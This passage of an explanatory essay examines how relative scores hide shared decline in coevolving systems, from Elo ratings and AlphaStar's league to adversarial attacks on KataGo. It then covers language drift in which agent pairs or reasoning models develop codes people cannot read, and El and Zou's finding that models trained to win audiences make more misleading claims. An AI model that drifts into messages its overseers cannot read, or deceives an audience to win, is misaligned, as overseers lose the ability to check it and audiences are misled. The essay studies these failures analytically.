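As with the firms that copied their top earner, the score is misleading even when the other players don't change. Against opponents that stay at (90, 90), a player that changes to (92, 80) raises its score but lowers its quality. The simplest number game is less misleading, because a higher number never lowers a player's score against unchanged opponents.

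### Equal players, poor play

Populations can also stop improving without disengaging from one another or cycling through the same strategies. In *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning* (1998), Ficici and Pollack called such outcomes "mediocre stable states".

Cartlidge illustrates the idea with two populations of chess players that take turns with the white pieces. If everyone deliberately loses as Black, everyone wins half their games and nobody needs to play well. This arrangement seems less stable than Cartlidge intends. A player that started trying as Black would still win every game as White, and any wins as Black would lift it above 50%. It can last only if such players rarely appear or are too weak to win as Black.

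His other example is stronger. One population produces coin tosses and the other predicts them, and the goal is for both to become unpredictable. Suppose half the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails. A coin that lands heads with probability p loses to the first half with probability p and to the second half with probability 1 − p, so its average loss rate is ½ whatever p is. A coin that always lands heads does as well as a fair one, so nothing pushes the coins towards fairness. The predictors can also average 50%, although each would lose every toss to a coin that always lands on the side it doesn't guess.

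Cartlidge knew of no method designed specifically for mediocre stability. In his experiments, the λ rule helped when he combined it with ways of keeping the population diverse.

### Testing against the past

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run to stay in the same place. In 1973, the biologist Leigh Van Valen used the image to describe species that have to keep adapting because their competitors do. Cliff and Miller applied it to the problem of measuring progress in coevolving programs in *Tracking the Red Queen* (1995). In a simulated chase, scores stay flat whether pursuers and evaders improve equally fast, get worse equally fast, or don't change at all.

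One way to check whether players are improving is to save the best player of every generation, match each one against the best opponents of all earlier generations, and plot the results as a grid of shades. A smooth change from light to dark suggests progress, diagonal bands suggest cycling, and an even grey suggests no change. Cartlidge later showed that some patterns are ambiguous and recommended using the plots alongside other methods.

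Even testing against a saved opponent can mislead for a while. In the two-number example, an observer who had saved a player with (90, 90) would see the next generation, (92, 80), beat it and record progress. The saved player beats every generation after that in the table, so the observer sees the decline one generation late.

Some researchers test their programs against opponents from outside the population. Cartlidge describes how Jordan Pollack and colleagues tested their evolved backgammon players against Pubeval, a program they kept unchanged throughout. Such a test can no longer distinguish between candidates once they all win or all lose. Good test opponents may also be as hard to design as the player itself.

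Rosin and Belew's *New Methods for Competitive Coevolution* (1997) describes a training method that saves the best player of each generation in a "hall of fame." New players compete against a sample of these saved players as well as against current opponents, so a player that can no longer beat an old strategy scores lower.

How much this helps depends on the share of games, w, that players have against the archive. Suppose the populations in the example have reached (92, 80), and the archive holds one player with (90, 90) and one with (92, 80). The existing players score 50% against their current opponents and 75% against the archive, for an overall score of 0.5 + 0.25w. The worse variant, (82, 82), scores 100% against current opponents but only 50% against the archive, for an overall score of 1 − 0.5w. The archive blocks the variant only if w is above two-thirds.

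Giving the archive more weight has drawbacks. Cartlidge notes that as the hall of fame grows, current opponents make up less and less of each player's test. Eventually the players are evolving against an almost fixed standard, and they can get stuck as in ordinary evolution. Playing all the old opponents also takes a lot of computing time.

Shi, Xie and Li (2025), in *Governing Strategic Dynamics*, try to get the benefit of a fixed reference while still allowing it to change. Each population keeps one "marker" player and replaces it only when the candidates meet certain conditions. A new player's fitness combines its result against the opposing marker with its average result against current opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, the aim was to play all three options equally often. The final distance from that mix, measured by KL divergence, was about 0.0005 with the marker and 0.088 for the same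 evolutionary method without it.

The rest of their evidence is more mixed. Two other methods came closer to the target than the marker method did in three-option rock-paper-scissors, and another did so in a version with 1,000 options. In two games where players needed to coordinate, plain evolution without a marker did at least as well. The marker seems useful mainly in games where strategies form rings.

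### What a rating can hide

Chess players and game-playing programs often have an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If two players have ratings of r and s, the system expects the first to score

1 / (1 + 10^((s − r)/400)).

The formula uses only the difference between the two ratings. A player rated 1,600 is expected to score about 64% against a player rated 1,500, as is a player rated 2,600 against one rated 2,500. After a tournament, each player's rating changes by a constant K times the difference between their actual and expected scores.

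Richter works through an example with K = 15. Five players start at 1,600 and all play one another. One player wins all four games against an expected score of two, so its rating rises by 30 points to 1,630. Another loses all four and falls to 1,570. After a second tournament the ratings are 1,642, 1,615, 1,600, 1,573 and 1,570. They still add up to 8,000, because some players gain the points that others lose. The average of this closed group would stay at 1,600 even if all five players became much better or much worse at chess.

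Richter suggests that a rating can stand in for objective fitness because it sums up more results than a single tournament does. The rating is less noisy as a result, but it still isn't an outside measure. Richter notes that a tournament cannot show whether the winner was good or the others were poor.

Ratings can also rise during a decline. In the two-number example, each new type of player beats the type it replaces, so a rating based only on matches between successive generations would rise at each step. Adding old opponents of known strength to the pool helps, but one number per player still cannot represent a ring, in which each player beats the next and the last beats the first.

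Balduzzi and colleagues made this limit precise in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019). They proved that the margin between two players in any such game can be split into two parts. The *transitive* part is the difference between the players' ratings, where a player's rating is its average result against the whole population. The *cyclic* part is the remainder, which averages zero for each player across the population.

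Three programs play one another. A beats B by 7 points, B beats C by 7, and C beats A by 1. If a program's result against itself counts as zero, A's average is (7 − 1)/3 = 2, B's is 0 and C's is −2.

| Match | Actual margin | Difference in strength | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +7 | +2 | +5 |
| B against C | +7 | +2 | +5 |
| C against A | +1 | −4 | +5 |

A has the highest strength and C the lowest, yet C beats A. The last column is a pure game of rock-paper-scissors, in which each program beats the next by 5.

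In *self-play*, a program trains by playing copies or earlier versions of itself. If the game is purely transitive, a version that beats its predecessor is also stronger against everyone else, so self-play produces real progress. If the game is purely cyclic, every player's average result is zero, so a new version that gains against its predecessor loses as much against others. Most interesting games mix the two. Separating a game into transitive and cyclic parts depends on the population used to calculate the averages, so it can reveal a cycle but not a decline that all the players share.

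Some games make self-play easier than others. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, became one of the best players in the world by playing against itself. Cartlidge mentions that researchers suspect the game itself was part of the reason, because the dice keep leading players into new positions and a losing player can still recover.

### A league of players with different jobs

StarCraft II, a video game in which players build armies and fight for territory, has many rings of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. For example, a strategy that defeats an early attack may lose to an opponent who skips the attack and builds a larger economy. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), Vinyals and colleagues describe how DeepMind's program AlphaStar dealt with these rings.

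DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a league that kept frozen copies of earlier players and contained three kinds of learner. The *main agents* had to do well against everyone. They played against themselves and past members of the league, and they met the opponents they found difficult more often. *Main exploiters* only had to find weaknesses in the main agents, even if other players could beat them easily. *League exploiters* looked for strategies that worked against the whole league.

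In ordinary self-play, two copies of an agent may never expose a weakness they share. An exploiter's score still depends on its opponents, but it earns its reward by finding such weaknesses in the main agent, which then has to correct them. The league also drew on play from outside itself, since its players began by imitating recorded human games and the exploiters could return to that starting point to search for a new line of attack.

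AlphaStar finished above 99.8% of ranked human players on the game's official server. In the researchers' comparison of training methods, plain self-play produced a player with a high Elo rating that was more likely to lose to its own past versions. Much of the difference between methods would not have shown in the rating alone.

A league takes a lot of computation because each exploiter must be trained separately. Its results also depend on how good the exploiters are, since training does not push the main agents to correct a weakness that no member of the league has found.

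### The hole in superhuman Go programs

In Go, researchers could look for weaknesses of this kind in programs that no human could beat in ordinary play. Two players take turns placing stones on a board and capture groups of each other's stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, one of the strongest programs, learned mainly through self-play.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained another program solely to defeat it. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo was stronger than any human. It built a small group of stones, let KataGo surround it with a large ring, and then gradually surrounded the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger to its ring until it was too late to save it, so the adversary could win without playing Go well.

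Human amateurs could beat the adversary. The adversary beat KataGo, and KataGo would easily beat the amateurs, so the three cannot be ranked from weakest to strongest. The adversary's strategy was also simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, used it without a computer's help during play and won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

In self-play, KataGo played both sides. If both sides misjudge a large ring of stones as safe from capture, neither will try to capture one, and the mistake loses no games. The shared weakness therefore doesn't show in the score, just as a shared decline didn't among the repair crews. Unlike the crews, though, KataGo had improved enormously by almost any ordinary measure. The case only partly matches collective goal drift, because the relative score hid a failure that all copies shared, but their play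 was generally moving towards the goal.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One added positions containing the trap to KataGo's training. Another alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, over several rounds. The third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the weakness.

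Some of the defended programs resisted known attacks, but all of them lost most of their games to adversaries newly trained against them. Most of the reliable new attacks were again variations on the ring, so the programs had apparently learned to recognise particular versions of the trap rather than the trap in general.

A stored attack is therefore a poor final test for a program that has trained on it. The attack stays fixed, as a reference should, but the program can learn to counter that particular attack. Training a new attacker against the finished program is a stronger test. It can reveal weaknesses but can't show that there are none, because a better attacker might still succeed where this one fails.

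### Language models that set their own exercises

By 2025, researchers were using self-play to train language models, partly because people can write only so many difficult problems. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Liu and colleagues trained models by having them play simple two-player games against themselves. A model trained on only one of these games, a three-card game called Kuhn poker, also improved on mathematics tests.

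The mathematics tests were essential to this finding, because a model that plays equally good copies of itself wins about half its games whatever it learns.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses programming exercises instead of a board game. One model both writes and solves them. The solver is rewarded for correct answers. The writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it gets nothing for an exercise the solver always or never gets right. An exercise solved 20% of the time therefore gives the writer a reward of 0.8, and one solved 90% of the time gives 0.1. The exception serves the same purpose as Cartlidge's λ, because the solver can't learn from an exercise it never gets right.

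Absolute Zero gets its correct answers by running the code, which gives it a fixed reference that most players in the number games lacked. The writer and the solver cannot drift together into treating 5 as the answer to 2 + 2, because the Python interpreter's output stays the same whatever they do. Other systems instead use the majority answer among the model's own attempts or the preferences of an audience, and those standards can change.

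The interpreter can check only whether the answers are correct, not whether the exercises are useful, and the difficulty of the exercises is still relative to the current solver. The two roles could end up training each other on an ever narrower kind of puzzle, like the tennis players who only learned to hit harder. Zhao and colleagues tested their models on separate mathematics and programming problems and found improvements, which is good evidence against that outcome in their experiments. A later run with another model or more training would need the same check, since the rewards inside the loop could look good whether or not the puzzles had narrowed.

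## Agents that drift from human language while their joint task succeeds

A conversation partner can adapt to the model it talks with, unlike the Python interpreter that checks Absolute Zero's answers. In the experiments below, researchers take two agents that have learned from human text and train them together on a task that requires communication, such as describing a picture so that the other agent can pick it out. Both agents earn a reward when the pair succeeds, whether or not a person would understand their messages, so each agent's self-assessment depends on whether its partner understands it.

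In *language drift*, the agents' messages move away from human language. This is a form of collective goal drift when the researchers want the pair to succeed in language that people can follow, but the pair's score keeps rising while the messages become harder to read. To detect this, someone has to compare the messages with human text or replace one of the agents with a person.

### Negotiating over books, hats and balls

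Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to divide a small pile of books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. They first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. The agents wrote fluently but compromised too readily, so the researchers had them practise negotiating for points.

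Only one agent learned during this practice, because the researchers had found that updating both "led to divergence from human language". The other agent had learned only from human negotiations and was now fixed, so its partner could not teach it a private code. After every four updates to increase its score, the learning agent also had one update on the human dialogues.

The paper describes how the researchers noticed the agents' language diverging from human language, froze one agent, continued training, tested the results on people and published their code. They wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and a private language would have been useless for that. This account differs from the popular story that Facebook, where most of the researchers worked, shut the system down out of fear when the agents invented their own language.

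A fixed partner prevents joint drift, but the learner's gains against it may not carry over to people. Practice raised the learner's average score against the imitation-trained agent from 5.4 to 7.1 points, but its average against people fell from 4.7 to 4.3 because fewer negotiations ended in a deal.

### Better German through worse English

Two years later, Lee, Cho and Kiela let both agents learn and measured how the language between them changed (*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, 2019). Agent A translated a French sentence into English, and agent B translated A's English into German. Both had already learned to translate by training on TED talks, and they then trained together on image captions.

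B learned to give the correct German caption a higher probability. A's reward was the logarithm of that probability:

reward for A = log p(correct German | A's English message).

The researchers also had the correct English captions, but used them only to evaluate A's messages. They scored both languages with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100:

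| Training on the captions | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| B only | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| A and B together | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| Together, with a reward for fluent English | 27.67 | 23.60 |
| Together, with rewards for fluency and for matching the picture | 28.08 | 24.75 |

Joint training raised the German score by about 8 points and lowered the English score by about 15. Most of the gain in German didn't require any drift, since training B alone had already added 6 points. Letting A change as well added only about 2 more and cut the English score by more than half.

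For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, A's message began "a old teaching black watching on the table" and repeated the last word several times. B still produced a German sentence about an older man looking at the table, but changed the jacket to a shirt. In another run, A used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 sentences where the correct English contained "child", although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

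A code like this could start by accident. Suppose A writes "punk" in a sentence about a child. B sees that the correct German word is "Kind" and becomes slightly more likely to translate "punk" that way. The next time A writes "punk", it gets slightly more reward, so the habit can grow. If A swaps words according to a code and B reverses the swap, the German stays the same and so does the reward. Similarly, a shared change cancelled out in the repair crews' scores.

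If B stayed fixed and understood only ordinary English, writing "punk" for "child" would usually lower A's reward. So A's reward is a reasonable guide to how clear its English is when B is fixed, but not when both agents can change together.

The cancellation allows drift, and other factors push the language away from English. Lee and colleagues suggest that B mainly needs the content words, so A's grammar can deteriorate. Training also gave A no incentive to end a message, so the researchers limited each one to the length of the French sentence.

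The German score is a sound measure in itself, because it compares the output with fixed human translations. Someone who only wants the German gets a better translation. The pair counts as drifting only if its users also want to read the English, for example to check where a mistake came from.

The last two rows of the table show attempts to prevent the drift. In the first, Lee and colleagues added a reward for messages that a fixed language model scored as likely English. This nearly doubled the English score, and the German improved too.

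A fluent message can still mean the wrong thing. In the researchers' example, two agents need to communicate "2 elephants and 1 lion" and do so with the sentence "democracy is a political system". A language model would rate the sentence as fluent, and the message would work as long as both agents knew the code. The researchers therefore added a reward for messages from which an image-search program could find the right picture. With rewards for both fluency and image search, the agents produced their best German, while their English stayed fairly close to its original level.

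### Drift in form, meaning and use

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, separated three kinds of drift in a simpler game. A speaker and a listener both see two cartoon scenes, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker sends a description, and both agents are rewarded if the listener picks the target.

*Structural drift* is a change in form, as when one speaker wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. The researchers measured it by the probability that a fixed language model assigned to the message. *Semantic drift* is a change in meaning, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground. They detected it by the probability that a fixed captioning model assigned to the message as a description of the target picture.

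*Pragmatic drift* is a change in use. The message can be good English and true of the picture, yet the listener takes something from it that a person would not. The researchers estimated this drift by comparing the trained listener's success with that of human listeners. On the harder pairs of pictures, where guessing would succeed half the time, the results were:

| Speaker | Success with its trained partner | Success with people |
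|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no training for reward | 77% | 78% |
| The same kind of model, then trained for reward | 82% | 62% |
| Trained for reward, with a penalty for leaving human language | 79% | 69% |
| Trained for reward only, with no human language to start from | 98% | 50% |

Training the captioning model for reward made it slightly better at communicating with its partner and much worse at communicating with people. The speaker with no human language had the highest score with its partner, but people could only guess what it meant.

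To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had a speaker choose among captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and accurate. When training changed only how the speaker chose its caption, the trained partner succeeded 88% of the time and people succeeded 92% of the time. When training could also change how both agents processed the pictures, the partner's success rate rose to 96% and people's success rate fell to 88%.

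In one game the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person had to guess which picture was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. The researchers suggest that the pair had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as a yellow hat or a difference in pixel brightness. A program that checked only the message's grammar and truth would not flag it.

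Apart from speakers using human captions, the speaker that people understood best was right for them 86% of the time. A frozen captioning model wrote 20 candidate descriptions, and the speaker learned only which one to send. This method works only if the frozen model already produces a suitable description, and the researchers expected it to work poorly with a general language model that wasn't closely tied to the picture.

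### Penalties for leaving a fixed language model

The penalty in the third row of the table compares the model in training with a frozen copy from before the training for reward. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this kind of penalty as a core technique for fine-tuning language models. If P is the model in training and Q is the fixed reference, the training maximises

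task reward − β × average of [log P(message) − log Q(message)].

The average is over messages that P produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the reference model would write "child" 99% of the time and "punk" 1% of the time. With natural logarithms, a model that always writes "child" has a divergence of only 0.01. One that uses each word half the time has a divergence of 1.61, and one that always writes "punk" has a divergence of 4.61. If β is 0.1, switching completely to "punk" lowers the reward by about 0.46. An arbitrary code that doesn't improve performance on the task therefore lowers the total reward, but a strange message still raises it if it helps the partner enough.

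In the picture game, the penalty raised success with people from 62% to 69% but lowered success with the trained partner from 82% to 79%. Success with people was still below the 78% that the captioning model achieved before any training for reward. This kind of penalty is also poorly suited to catching pragmatic drift, because "Mike has a hat" can be a likely message under both models.

In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found that adding a KL penalty in the translation game made both the German and the English worse than using no penalty. The penalty rewards messages that are likely under a reference model, but it also rewards variety, which the researchers blamed for the result. When they removed the part that rewards variety, both scores were better than with unrestrained joint training. Their reference was a language model trained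 on image captions, and they reported only one penalty strength, saying that others did no better. The result therefore does not show that KL penalties fail in general.

### Seeded iterated learning

The main method that Lu and colleagues proposed has the agents learn the task together for a while, and then passes on what they have learned through a short period of imitation. In the translation game, the sender is the French–English agent and the receiver is the English–German agent. Each round works as follows:

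1. Copy the current sender and receiver, the "students", to make a pair of "teachers".
2. Train the teachers together for 4,000 steps to improve the German. Their English may begin to drift.
3. Have the teacher sender translate French sentences into English, and train the student sender to imitate these translations for only 200 steps.
4. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver to work with it for 300 steps.
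5. Discard the teachers and start again from the students.

The method is "seeded" because the first students already know human language. It relies on keeping the imitation short. A student can quickly learn regular patterns because they appear in many of the teacher's sentences, while rare, odd habits are more likely to disappear. In most rounds, a fixed language model scored the student's English as more natural than the teacher's.

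Lu and colleagues compared this with a simpler remedy, in which the agents keep practising on their original human translations while they learn the task. The weight in the table is the importance of that practice relative to the joint task:

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the captions | 15.68 | 29.39 |
| Receiver only | 22.02 | 29.39 |
| Both together | 27.11 | 14.50 |
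| Both, with practice on human text, weight 0.1 | 27.43 | 19.16 |
| Both, with practice on human text, weight 1 | 27.35 | 29.73 |
| Both, with practice on human text, weight 5 | 24.64 | 30.84 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 |

Training on human text could protect the English, but giving that training a high weight lowered the German score by almost 3 points. Seeded iterated learning had the best German score and kept the English at its original level. Training on human text with a weight of 1 came close on both measures, so the advantage of seeded iterated learning over a well-chosen weight was small.

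The method doesn't remove the pressure to drift. When the researchers switched back to ordinary joint training partway through, the English score began to fall sharply while the German score kept improving. The method also has no fixed reference after the start, because each student continues from the previous one. Restarting every student from the original model would provide one, but when the researchers tried this, the German score soon stopped rising.

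A steady BLEU score didn't guarantee readable sentences either. For "a man cooking burgers on a black grill", the method produced "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". In a small test, the 22 participants clearly preferred its sentences to those from unrestrained joint training, but the comparison with sentences from training on human text was inconclusive.

Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found weaknesses in two remedies for language drift in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*. Practice on human text could collapse late in training, while seeded iterated learning made the model worse at predicting human-written text. They combined the two methods to reduce both problems.

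### When every character costs time

These experiments used small networks, and their agents drifted because training changed them. More recent language models can develop a private language just by reading their earlier messages. Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GlossoGen* with GPT 5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. One agent could see a fictional alien patient's symptoms and treat the patient, while the other had the list of treatments. They had to exchange information before time ran out, and every character they sent used one second.

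The researchers ran 120 simulations of 15 rounds each, with either 2,000 or 150 seconds per round. In half of them, the agents could discuss their performance between rounds, with no limit on length. The researchers measured how far the messages were from ordinary English using perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts a text less accurately. Average perplexity was 320 with 2,000-second rounds and no discussions, and about 1,700 with 150-second rounds and discussions.

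The agents stayed in English when they had plenty of time. Under time pressure, they often developed short codes that people could not understand, but only if the agents could discuss conventions between rounds. High perplexity alone would not prove that the messages were unreadable, since even a familiar abbreviation can raise it.

This is a weaker case of collective goal drift than the translation game, because the agents openly agreed on their codes and the researchers penalized long messages. But it shows that capable models can leave English without joint training when the task rewards brevity. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also found that a new agent could learn an existing code by watching messages and actions, without seeing the discussions in which the others had defined it. Even weaker models that never invented a code could do this. A program that monitors agents might learn their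 code in the same way, although the newcomers in this experiment were teammates.

Developers may also choose unreadable messages to save money. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) tested deliberately compressed messages between agents. Two agents using Gemini 3.1 Pro needed 39% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models process, and kept 96.6% of their original score. Gemini paired with GPT-5.4 used 44% fewer tokens and kept 99.7%. Some systems pass internal data between models instead of words, as *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes, so an outside observer has nothing to read.

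### A model that is its own reader

A similar problem can occur without a partner. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often train them with a reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct. The model then has to be able to use its written reasoning, but the reasoning doesn't have to be understandable to anyone else.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied this drift in small models solving school mathematics problems. They trained some copies of each model to imitate written solutions and others only to reach correct answers. They then gave other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and asked them to guess the answer it was leading to. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow when it came from copies trained only for correct answers. For Qwen, which could already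 solve many of the problems, there was almost no difference.

Models from separate Llama runs trained for correct answers also had more trouble following one another than those trained by imitation, and the same was true of Gemma. The runs for each had started from the same model and used the same problems, but apparently drifted in different directions. One would expect this if many different codes work equally well for the model that uses them.

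Sullivan and Koller also proved that any fixed limit on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift compares both the reasoning and the answers with what people would produce, so the result does not prove that better reasoning must become less readable. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons in exactly the same words but answers correctly 99.99% of the time. The model's drift is about 0.6, and this grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 100%.

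One argument is that if people usually get a problem wrong, a model that copies their reasoning but reaches the right answer must be using the words differently. This is reasonable, but a model could also solve the problem with better reasoning in plain English, which would differ from what people usually write without being harder to read.

One possible safeguard is to check what agents mean by their words. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes testing agents on the same events, limiting them to terms on which they rarely disagree, and repeating the tests to detect later changes. This reduced disagreement by 51% in an experiment with fine-tuned language models. But the test scores agents only against one another, so two agents that both use "punk" for "child" would pass unless their answers were also compared with a person's.

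## Language models trained to beat each other for an audience

The agents in the translation game needed only to be understood by each other. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to please an audience choosing between two messages. After training, the models won more often, but in most cases they also made more unsupported or inflammatory claims, despite instructions to stick to the facts.

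The title refers to Moloch, a god who, according to the Bible, demanded child sacrifice. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces El and Zou's use of the name to blogger Scott Alexander's 2014 essay about races to the bottom, in which competition pushes each competitor into choices that leave them all worse off.

### How a model competes with its own drafts

El and Zou set three writing tasks. The model wrote a sales pitch from an Amazon product description, a campaign speech from a real candidate's biography, or a social media post from a news article. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small and freely available. Training on an item took three steps:

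1. The model writes two messages about the item, reasoning before each one.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a model from OpenAI, plays 20 different characters. Each character comments on both messages and picks one.
3. The model learns from the message that most of the characters picked.

El and Zou compared two training methods. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate the winning message and the reasoning behind it, and the losing message is discarded. *Text feedback* also trains the model to predict what each character said about the two messages. The idea is that comments, unlike votes, can show which part of a pitch worked.

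No second company or rival model takes part in the training. Each model competes only against its own other draft, and it goes through the process once. El and Zou then tested each trained version on new items against the untrained model and against the version trained the other way. These are its win rates against the untrained model:

| Task | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
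|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

A win rate is a relative score, so El and Zou also needed an outside measure. They had GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, check each message for particular kinds of bad conduct, usually by comparing it with the source text. The next table gives the percentage of messages it flagged:

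| What GPT-4o flagged | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language (elections) | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
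| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Averaged across the two training methods, bad conduct rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and check. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell under both methods even though its posts became more popular.

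The changes could be small. One trained model described a watch case as "silicone" when the product description did not mention silicone. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the article was at least 78.

### The figures in the abstract

The abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from Llama models trained with different methods. With rejection fine-tuning, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 5.7%. With text feedback, sales rose by 5.9% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%.

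The election figures combine results from different models and training methods. The 4.9% gain in vote share comes from Llama with text feedback, while the 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Llama with text feedback produced 26.2% more disinformation and 8.5% more populist rhetoric, so the combination makes the rise in disinformation look smaller and the rise in populism look larger than they were for that model and method. The social media figures all come from Qwen with text feedback. The listing of El and Zou's paper for the machine-learning conference ICML has the same abstract.

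The units differ too. The 6.3 is how many percentage points the win rate is above 50%, while the 14.0% is a relative increase from a small base. The share of Llama's pitches containing misrepresentation rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches per thousand.

### Level scores, lower standards

When Qwen's two trained versions compete on sales pitches, the one trained with text feedback wins 49.9% of the time. Yet GPT-4o flagged about 15 of the 1,024 pitches from one version and 13 from the other as misleading, compared with 9 from the untrained model. Two shops using these versions would split their customers evenly, as they would have before the training, so neither could tell from its share that both were misleading buyers more often.

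Qwen gained almost nothing in sales, however, so a shop would have little reason to use the trained version. The pressure to train is clearer on social media. Suppose two news accounts both use Qwen and compete for likes:

| Versions the two accounts use | Share of likes | Posts with unsupported numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Both untrained | 50% each | 1.7% |
| One trained with text feedback, one untrained | 57.5% and 42.5% | 4.8% and 1.7% |
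| Both trained with text feedback | 50% each | 4.8% |

Each account gains by training, whether or not the other does. Once both have trained, each is back at 50%, and their readers see almost three times as many posts with unsupported numbers. The last row follows from symmetry, as in self-play. Firms that copy the top earner similarly lose the benefit of a higher output once their rivals match it.

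The win rate is a poor measure of accurate reporting even before the other account trains, because the trained version beats an unchanged opponent while inventing more numbers. Like the copying firms' scores, it rewards the wrong behaviour and hides a change that everyone shares.

The table describes an incentive, though, not an observed race. El and Zou never let two trained models adapt to each other over several rounds, so they could not see whether the numbers would keep getting worse or level off.

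### How much the numbers can bear

Many of the increases are too small to rely on individually. If each message is treated as an independent sample, two versions with a true misrepresentation rate of about 1% would typically differ by about half a percentage point by chance, which is about how much Qwen's rate rose in sales. In the table, only Qwen's increases on social media clearly exceed this kind of variation. The other increases are more persuasive as a group because all 16 comparisons went the same way, although they share baselines and so are not fully independent.

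A reader commenting on Language Log objected to the "spurious precision" of claims such as 188.6% more disinformation. El and Zou's second experiment supports this complaint. They repeated the work with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and urban or rural residence. The text-feedback version of Qwen again put unsupported numbers in 4.79% of its social media posts, but this time that was a rise of 77.4% over the untrained model. The rise was smaller because the untrained model's rate was 2.70%, compared with 1.66% in the first experiment. The untrained model had not been trained on either audience, so the difference between its two rates is presumably chance.

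Training raised win rates at least as much on average with the second audience as with the first, but bad conduct now rose in only six of the ten combinations of model and check. Misrepresentation and populist language still increased for both models, while unsafe encouragement fell for both. Qwen's sales results fit the idea of a bargain especially poorly. With the first audience, its win rate barely rose and it misrepresented more, while with the second, text feedback raised its win rate to 57.8% and misrepresentation barely changed.

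The checks are also narrower than their names suggest. "Disinformation" means a message contains a number or quantity that isn't in the source, so the check would flag a true figure that the model already knew and miss a false claim without a number. People who labelled 20 messages for each check agreed with GPT-4o on 16 to 18 of them. That agreement is reasonable, but it doesn't show how often GPT-4o flags a message wrongly, which matters a lot when it flags only one message in a hundred.

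El and Zou tested whether the gains carried over to people. They showed pairs of product descriptions to 38 people, who preferred the one from Llama trained with text feedback in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% from the simulated audience. The statistical test treated the 925 choices as independent, although they came from 38 people and 49 pairs of descriptions, so it understates the uncertainty. The participants also judged only which description would make them more likely to buy, and did not receive a product that could have disappointed them.

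Both the simulated shoppers and the human participants had to pick one of the two descriptions, but a real customer can leave without buying anything. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones in 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The simulation closely matched people who eventually bought, but it overstated the interest of those who didn't. After a sales pitch, simulated customers were still considering the purchase 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real customers. A model trained on such an audience could learn to overestimate how well pressure works. El and Zou's audience was also unusual in that its characters included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

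### Does it take a rival?

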